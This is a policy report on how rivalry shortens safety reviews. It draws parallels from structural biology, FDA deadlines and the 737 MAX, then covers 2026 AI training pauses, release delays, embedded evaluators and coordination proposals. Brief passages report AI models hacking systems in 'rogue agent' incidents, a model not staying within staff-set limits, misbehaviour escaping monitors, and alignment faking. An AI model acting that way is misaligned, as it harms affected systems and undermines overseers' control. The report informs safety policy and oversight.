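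Hill and Stein also ran an experiment on 309 structural biologists. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, with a score 3.4% lower. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, people in every field said they would hurry, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. The projects were imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit they would skip a check. But only the participants' belief about a rival differed, so the experiment shows that expecting a rival can be enough to change a planned schedule.

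Other scientists later closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by producing better versions of the rushed structures, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and they usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats they count and what each one costs. They don't conclude that science needs less competition, because rivalry may also make people work harder.

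Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding races between rival teams. A team that announced it had grown a protein crystal could usually expect others not to work on the same protein while it worked out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### Drug reviews near a deadline

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on applications by target dates. In 2008 the targets were ten months for most new drugs and six for priority drugs, and the agency aimed to meet them 90% of the time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. A review can last longer than its target because the FDA may respond to an application by asking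 for more evidence. No law obliges the agency to meet the dates, but Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, which gives officials a reason to meet them.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals were concentrated in the weeks before review deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at any other time. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

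The odds ratio of 5.5 for withdrawal is very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, that ratio would mean about 10% of drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn, with a range of 2.6% to 36% across the interval.

A few months later, FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that fixing them made the evidence for a difference much weaker. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. The original odds are therefore better read as a first estimate than as a settled result. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors published a fuller analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Records of the FDA's expert committees suggested that the deadlines interfered with discussion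 late in the review.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or a safety alert. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days.

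These results could also reflect the drugs themselves rather than deadline pressure. The FDA can quickly approve a drug with clear evidence, while a doubtful one takes all the time available, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. Carpenter's comparison partly addresses this objection because it includes drugs approved after their deadlines, which had also taken a long time. If difficulty explained everything, those drugs should have had at least as many safety problems, which they did not. But the agency may have missed deadlines for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and no experiment has separated the effect of deadlines from the effect of difficulty.

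The deadlines also had benefits. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee programme had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Faster review can therefore be worthwhile even if it lets through more unsafe drugs, depending on how much good the products do. The same is true of AI models, but their benefits are much harder to measure than a drug's.

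### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 jets from Airbus, and Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. The result, the 737 MAX, reached airlines in May 2017, 16 months after the A320neo.

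The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor, and pilots' manuals didn't mention the software. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

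In September 2020, a US House committee published the most detailed account of the schedule pressure, concluding that competition with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing's managers had a strong reason to play down anything new. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within a few seconds.

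Most of the safety work took place inside Boeing, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators also heard of such pressure, and reported in October 2019 that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across many documents, so the FAA never assessed it as a whole. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during testing in 2016, and important FAA staff didn't know.

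After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

The main objection is that one disaster can't show how often a rival's product leads to unsafe work. Airbus was under pressure too, and its jet had no comparable fault. The 737 MAX's certification also took about five years, which is not a short review. Indonesia's investigators listed a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency among the causes of the first crash, along with Boeing's design. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation department reported in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating work was generally sound.

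Investigators' documents on the Boeing 737 MAX make the role of the rival clearer than in most cases. The strongest evidence is about particular choices, such as leaving MCAS out of the pilot manual, rather than the length of the review. A record of when the review began and ended would not show those choices.

### What carries over to AI releases

| | Proteins | Drugs | 737 MAX | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
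| Source of the hurry | Fear that another team will publish first | Regulator's target date | A320neo | Expected launch by another developer |
| Who checks | The scientists, journal referees and the database | FDA | Boeing staff and the FAA | Mostly the developer's staff |
| Standard | Fixed numerical scores | Clinical trials under set rules | Detailed certification rules | Mostly the developer's own, often revised |
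| When defects appear | Better version after 3.1 years on average | First safety event after about four years, in Downing's data | First crash after 17 months | Hours for some jailbreaks, unknown for rare misconduct |

The laboratory study is the closest parallel to how rivals push AI companies to hurry. In its mathematical model, scientists rush more when first place is worth much more than second, when a competitor is likely, and when the teams started at about the same time. The last two conditions clearly hold among the leading American AI companies. The first is less certain, because several of them sell similar models side by side. Hill and Stein also point out that rushing lowers quality only where quality depends on steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Much of a safety review is steady effort, such as searching for jailbreaks, repeating runs and reading records of what a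 model did.

Boeing is the better guide to reviews inside a company. Its employees had to approve their own employer's design while managers watched the schedule, and an AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position. The drug studies indicate that a deadline set in advance can affect outside reviewers too. METR or AISI would face the same problem if a developer gave them only a few days before an announced launch.

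A company learns less from a rushed review when the defects appear late. By the time a drug gets its warning or a better structure replaces a poor one, the people who made the decision have already benefited from being early. AI companies learn of some faults within hours because millions of people use their models, but a fault that appears only in rare situations could go unnoticed for months.

Time pressure is probably more harmful in AI because the field lacks settled test standards. A biologist in a hurry knows which scores the database will calculate, and a drug company knows which trials it must run. AI safety staff often have to invent the test first, which is hard to do against a deadline. The lack of standards also makes the harm harder to measure, since there is no public score for comparing the quality of reviews.

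Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need a regulator's permission to sell their products. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug even when its maker is racing a competitor, and certifying the Boeing 737 MAX took five years even under weakened oversight. American AI developers need no such permission, so pressure from rivals could affect their safety reviews more than the drug figures suggest.

Imitation is also far quicker in AI. Boeing took almost six years to put its competitor to the A320neo into service, a patent protects a new drug for years, and a biologist who publishes first keeps the credit for being first. An AI company may lose its lead in weeks, so it gains less from each early release. But the next race begins almost at once, and a company that cuts two weeks of testing from every model may do so several times a year. The evidence from the three fields doesn't cover reviewers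 who face a new rival every few months, so the size of the effects can't be applied to AI, though the direction probably can.

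## Cases in which developers held models back

AI developers have sometimes kept testing a model while rivals released theirs. In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, due out within days, might help people make biological weapons unless it had better safeguards. The company's testers and outside biosecurity experts, who were all attending a security conference in Santa Cruz, examined the model from a hotel room, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Amodei turned down the testers' offer to finish in 72 hours. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it on 24 February, a little later than planned. xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later.

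The delay affected only the release and was probably too short to hurt Anthropic much. But Amodei accepted it before he knew the test results. A bad result would have obliged Anthropic to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market until stronger safeguards were ready. The case is good evidence that a company under pressure can wait for a test result, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a bad one.

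Anthropic seems to have paid far more for an earlier delay. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first version of Claude but held it back for further safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut". He had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one started anyway, because a company that waits alone can't stop a competitor that is ready to launch. The delay didn't push Anthropic out of the market, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable model on sale.

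### Pauses after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed break-ins by their own models, and both paused some training. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It had also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

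OpenAI put Astra on sale on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. Within a week of the launch, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a blog post by Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who believed that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pausing training lengthens a model's safety review only if managers also delay its release.

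The August pauses are also a poor test of what a company does when its rivals keep going. Axios described a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing no matter what the others do. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each just had an incident, and their pauses probably overlapped, so each lost less ground to its closest competitor than it would have by pausing alone.

Another incident followed on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the training run involved and soon said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause seems to have covered some internal use as well as training.

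OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It made the decision on 28 September because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that staff set for it. Of all the cases in 2026, this one counts most directly against the claim that competition leaves no choice, because OpenAI dropped a planned launch after finding a fault in the model's conduct. Two rivals released models around the same time. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the decision, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October.

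The decision was probably easier because Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a new model. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a launch. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

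Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed launching a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The evidence is thin, since it comes from his own remark. He made it while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself.

### Claude Fable 5 and the American government

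In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 to comply with export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, and later restored access. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities and forced OpenAI to delay the model's full launch and split access into restricted tiers.

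The suspension used up much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in public releases. Fable 5 came out 30 days before GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers could use it for only about 12 of those days. OpenAI could not take full advantage of the suspension because the government also held back Sol.

This case is weak evidence about whether a company can resist rival pressure, since Anthropic had no choice, but it shows that a government can make competing companies wait at roughly the same time. The Trump administration has argued that competition with China means the United States must not slow down, yet it was willing to keep the two strongest American models from most customers for a few weeks. Fortune adds that officials imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. A company can't plan its tests around a suspension without knowing what would end it.

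### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay on pacing that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its safety progress by January.

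Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend and value. Weights are easier to protect if the security is in place before training produces them, because they can be stolen as soon as they exist. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems for this purpose. According to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

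Moving these staff may slow Anthropic down more than the six-week delay does. Anthropic can still improve its existing models during the delay, but people who have left the model-building teams won't be there when pretraining starts. At the pace METR measured, six weeks would bring as much progress as 11 weeks did before.

Amodei also announced a hold on releases, which bears more directly on safety review. Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says that it postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of the company, so the hold either began after that date or covers only more capable models.

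The affected models probably already exist. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, though these may include the two November updates. If the affected models do exist, Anthropic is withholding finished models from general sale until it is better at detecting misuse, while rivals are free to release theirs.

Anthropic also restricts how its staff use a newly trained model that "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training, staff may not use such a model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Two weeks is longer than outside testers often get, so it could give staff time to find a serious fault before they use the model to build its successor. Amodei calls the rule an experiment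 and wants Congress to require a much longer wait from every frontier developer.

### What the delays cost

| Case | What the developer held back | Length | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release | Days | xAI and OpenAI released new models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | General release | About 15 weeks | No public model had equalled its hacking results by April |
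| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A model already on sale | About 18 days | The government also delayed GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of its training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused some training |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Training, tests and some internal use | Until it had more safeguards | Google and Anthropic continued releasing models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Beyond its planned October date | Google and Anthropic continued releasing models |
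| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Release | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic's newest models, November 2026 | General release | Until it detects misuse better | Unclear |

Developers say these delays hurt them competitively, but they have published almost nothing that would let outsiders measure the harm. OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had done it real competitive harm, Free Press Journal reported. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* gives much the same account, and neither article gives a figure for the harm. OpenAI also wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It therefore couldn't be sure how much of an advantage it was giving its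 rivals.

OpenAI made this claim while arguing for shared standards that would keep careful companies from falling behind, so it had a reason to stress the cost. Altman had been more positive in September, when he said that putting more effort into safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). If he is right, trust may make up for some of the lost sales, but that benefit would be even harder to measure.

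Amodei has come closest to estimating how much of its lead a developer loses by delaying a release. In October he wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos Preview from general release between February and June. Anthropic's staff used the model during those months, so the loss was more commercial than technical.

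Google's releases show how hard it is to attribute losses to a delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and it claims that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that coding was probably Anthropic's fastest-growing business. But Google began these releases before Anthropic's delay could have affected the market, since a model due to start pretraining in November 2026 would not have been on sale that month. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will be when its next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

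Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. They gained 15.9% and closed at $106.45, ABC News reported. The shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Several other things happened at about the same time as the announcement, so the rise does not establish that investors reward caution.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, which pushes up prices, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Anthropic's shares had already gained about 11% the previous Friday. They were up more than 3% again before the market opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*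 (2026), published about 15 minutes before Axios ran its story on the essay. There were also rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hasn't confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as overblown.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering. In it, the company said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors who had read it knew about the delay, which was the main setback, but perhaps not about the hold on releases.

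Even if the essay did move the price, investors could have had reasons unrelated to safety. Some may have thought that a company afraid of its next model must have a very strong one, and others that stricter laws would keep smaller competitors out. To separate these effects, an analyst would at least need to compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies on the same day and allow for the index funds' purchases. A higher share price would not show whether the delay made the model safer.

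### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic presents its delays as part of a race to the top. Besides the effect on hiring, Amodei expects other developers to adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes. He also expects the company's risk analyses to help the public hold all developers to account. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests can benefit everyone without intending to. The effect depends on customers, staff or journalists preferring the careful company, since otherwise its rivals would have little reason to copy it.

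Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety measures. After Anthropic introduced a safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, TIME reported. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Influence also runs the other way, as OpenAI announced its August pause before Anthropic did.

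In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the promise on embedded evaluators excellent but thinks the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In his view, even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate, so they don't make up for drawing others into the race to build superintelligence. If a company raises its rivals to an inadequate standard but also speeds them all up, it could leave the public in more danger.

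Other critics object to Anthropic's existence on similar grounds. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, believes that its employees are sincere but argues that a safety-minded company building powerful AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted on his own writing, also credited the company with good faith but told Bloomberg Businessweek that, whatever a company's intentions, "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe".

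Anthropic's success has sharpened these objections. In 2022 it was a start-up of about 50 people that could claim no one would listen to it unless it was at the frontier. When it announced the November delay, it was worth more than a trillion dollars and its models were among the strongest on sale. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some say it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Shortly before the share offering, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading.

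The Next Web describes a paradox in Anthropic's first half of 2026, when the company withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model anyway and filed for a share offering. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly coincide with product launches and fundraising. For example, the company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. The blog admits it can't prove anyone timed them. Coincidence is a plausible explanation, because Anthropic released a new model every month or two in 2026 and was preparing its share offering for much of the year, so almost any warning would have been close to one event or another.

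Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. David Sacks accused its co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to gain control over regulation, though Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, thinks Clark and Amodei are not faking their concern. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. The pretraining delay is some evidence against his view, if it happened as Anthropic describes.

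Outsiders can't fully check this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company will decide for itself when its work on security and alignment is good enough. Its author still believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has no comparable backing. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the blog found no promise that anyone would check compliance with the rule or publish a record of how the company had used the model.

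It is also too early to tell from the November delay whether one developer's restraint leads others to follow. Google had released all four of its Gemini 4 models before Amodei published his essay, so those releases weren't a response to his announcement. A better test will come in 2027, if a competitor with a chance to overtake Anthropic holds back a model of its own.

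## Coordination between companies and governments as the alternative

A developer that delays a release alone gives up sales without knowing whether anyone else will wait. If its closest rivals waited too, each could finish its review and none would fall behind the others. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed several ways to arrange this, from private promises to laws, and had tried some of them by December 2026. Any such arrangement needs a way for each company to check whether the others are complying, and a reason for them to comply when it becomes expensive.

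### When waiting pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the conditions for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treat a race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A company cooperates by maintaining an acceptable amount of testing and other safety work, and it can still compete on everything else.

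Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't cut safety work in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. AI companies face weaker pressure to make safe products because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay.

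Whether a company does better by waiting depends on what it expects its rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when

p × (both wait) + (1 − p) × (wait alone) > p × (release alone) + (1 − p) × (both release).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer values the outcome at 10 if both it and its rival wait for safety review to finish, 2 if only the rival releases early, 8 if only the developer does, and 5 if both do. If the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will wait, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and releasing early is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance is higher than 60% and release early if it thinks the chance is lower.

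| Situation | Both wait | Wait alone | Release alone | Both release | How sure the developer must be that its rival will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 60% |
| Waiting alone costs less | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 33% |
| Coming first is worth more | 10 | 2 | 12 | 5 | No level is enough |
| Coming first is worth more, but early release brings a fine of 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Waiting always pays |

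When coming first is worth 12, a developer releases early even if it completely trusts its rival, so goodwill can't solve the problem. A fine can solve it by making early release the worse choice whatever the rival does.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they are more confident that others will cooperate, they gain more if everyone does, they lose less by cooperating alone, they gain less by not cooperating when others do, and they all lose more if nobody cooperates. Cooperation is harder between close rivals, because a company that stops cooperating can overtake the others. This makes cooperation hard for the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart.

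Trust and incentives strengthen each other. A company that is open about what it does gives others a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it more reason to stay open. Suspicion can grow in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, since a company may break a vague agreement by mistake. Repeated releases also help, because a company that breaks an agreement now can expect its rivals to do the same next time. This deterrent would disappear if progress became so fast that one company could gain a permanent lead.

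To improve the odds, they suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the process to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. The first may be the easiest. Their analysis assumes that being first is quite valuable, but they concede that this may not be true of AI, because late entrants to other markets have often done better by copying the leader's research and learning from its experience. A company that overestimates the value of being first might stop hurrying if it saw better evidence.

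### Promises that depend on what others do

OpenAI made one of the industry's earliest conditional promises in the Charter it adopted as a small research laboratory. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

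To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was close, careful and shared its values, and then give up much of its own business. It would work out the details case by case. Outsiders can't tell whether the conditions have been met, because OpenAI judges each of them itself. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, which is rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. OpenAI's later statement, *our principles*, is looser. In it, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, but it doesn't say what would start one.

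Anthropic's promise to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations once it is confident that rivals do has a related defect, because every company can wait for another to go first. A promise would work better if it depended on an event that outsiders could see. For example, a company could promise to test every final model for eight weeks before release once two named competitors had signed the same text. Its rivals would know exactly what would trigger the commitment, and the company would lose nothing until they signed. The companies would still need to know when each had finished its final model, which only insiders can see.

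Company leaders have also been vague about what they would accept if everyone joined. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Negotiators would need his answer to know whether Anthropic objects only to pausing alone or to any pause.

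### Common thresholds

Companies could also agree on limits to AI capability. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles of this kind. The first would set limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

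OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance on average has a perplexity of roughly 8, and better models have lower numbers. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, although competitors could learn from the figures. According to People Matters, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress and of monitoring in an essay eight days earlier.

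A single number such as perplexity is attractive because a company can report it without revealing how it built the model. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and none has trained on it, so somebody would have to keep the test secret and run it. Perplexity also reflects the first phase of training better than the later phases, on which developers now spend much of their computing power. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking ability if only one had been trained to hack.

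For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate monitorability, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. A strict test might have held back OpenAI's own flagship, GPT-6 Astra, because the company's monitors caught less of its misbehaviour than of its predecessor's. However, OpenAI gave no figure for the first threshold and named nobody to judge whether a company had met it. It accepts in its post that the standards will always require some judgement. Companies could easily agree on thresholds that none of them expects to reach for a year, and such an agreement would not lengthen any review.

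The thresholds also apply to progress rather than release, so a company below them could still sell a model before finishing its tests. OpenAI's proposal would need a separate rule about what a developer must finish before launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his September plan because rivals can't check one another's promises without them. The evaluators would see the training process as well as the finished model, verify that each company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

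On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work inside the company. They have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

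Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic has set for evaluators of frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have access that includes details of how it trained the models and how the safeguards work, and be free to publish. So far only METR has the full set of rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

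Outside reviewers had to negotiate for the right to publish. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, had found that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared leaking trade secrets. To judge a model's risks, reviewers need some of the information that companies most want to protect. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on its access.

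Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November report on the company's pace of development. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it, ETV Bharat reports, so the report is not quite a test of that scheme. But Anthropic's reasons for the redactions will apply just as much to the work of embedded evaluators.

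Anthropic compares the independent researchers to whom it has given employee-level access to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this comparison counts against the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some things would go unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the news the best he had seen all week. Both can be right, since Krell would also rather have the six researchers than nobody.

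Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while the AI companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. Even METR, which takes no payment from the companies, therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

Embedded evaluators could have access to internal schedules, which outsiders have lacked. They could see whether managers set a launch date before the tests were finished, which tests staff dropped, and how long the final model was available for testing. They could also tell a company, without revealing secrets, that its rival had kept its promised testing period. But they can't stop a launch, and planned launch dates are commercially sensitive, so the public might learn of a shortened review only after the model was on sale.

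### Waiting before a model works on its successors

A company speeds up its progress when it immediately uses a new model to help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep this process from getting out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps create another. Anthropic waits 14 days, but Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and let a qualified agency extend it.

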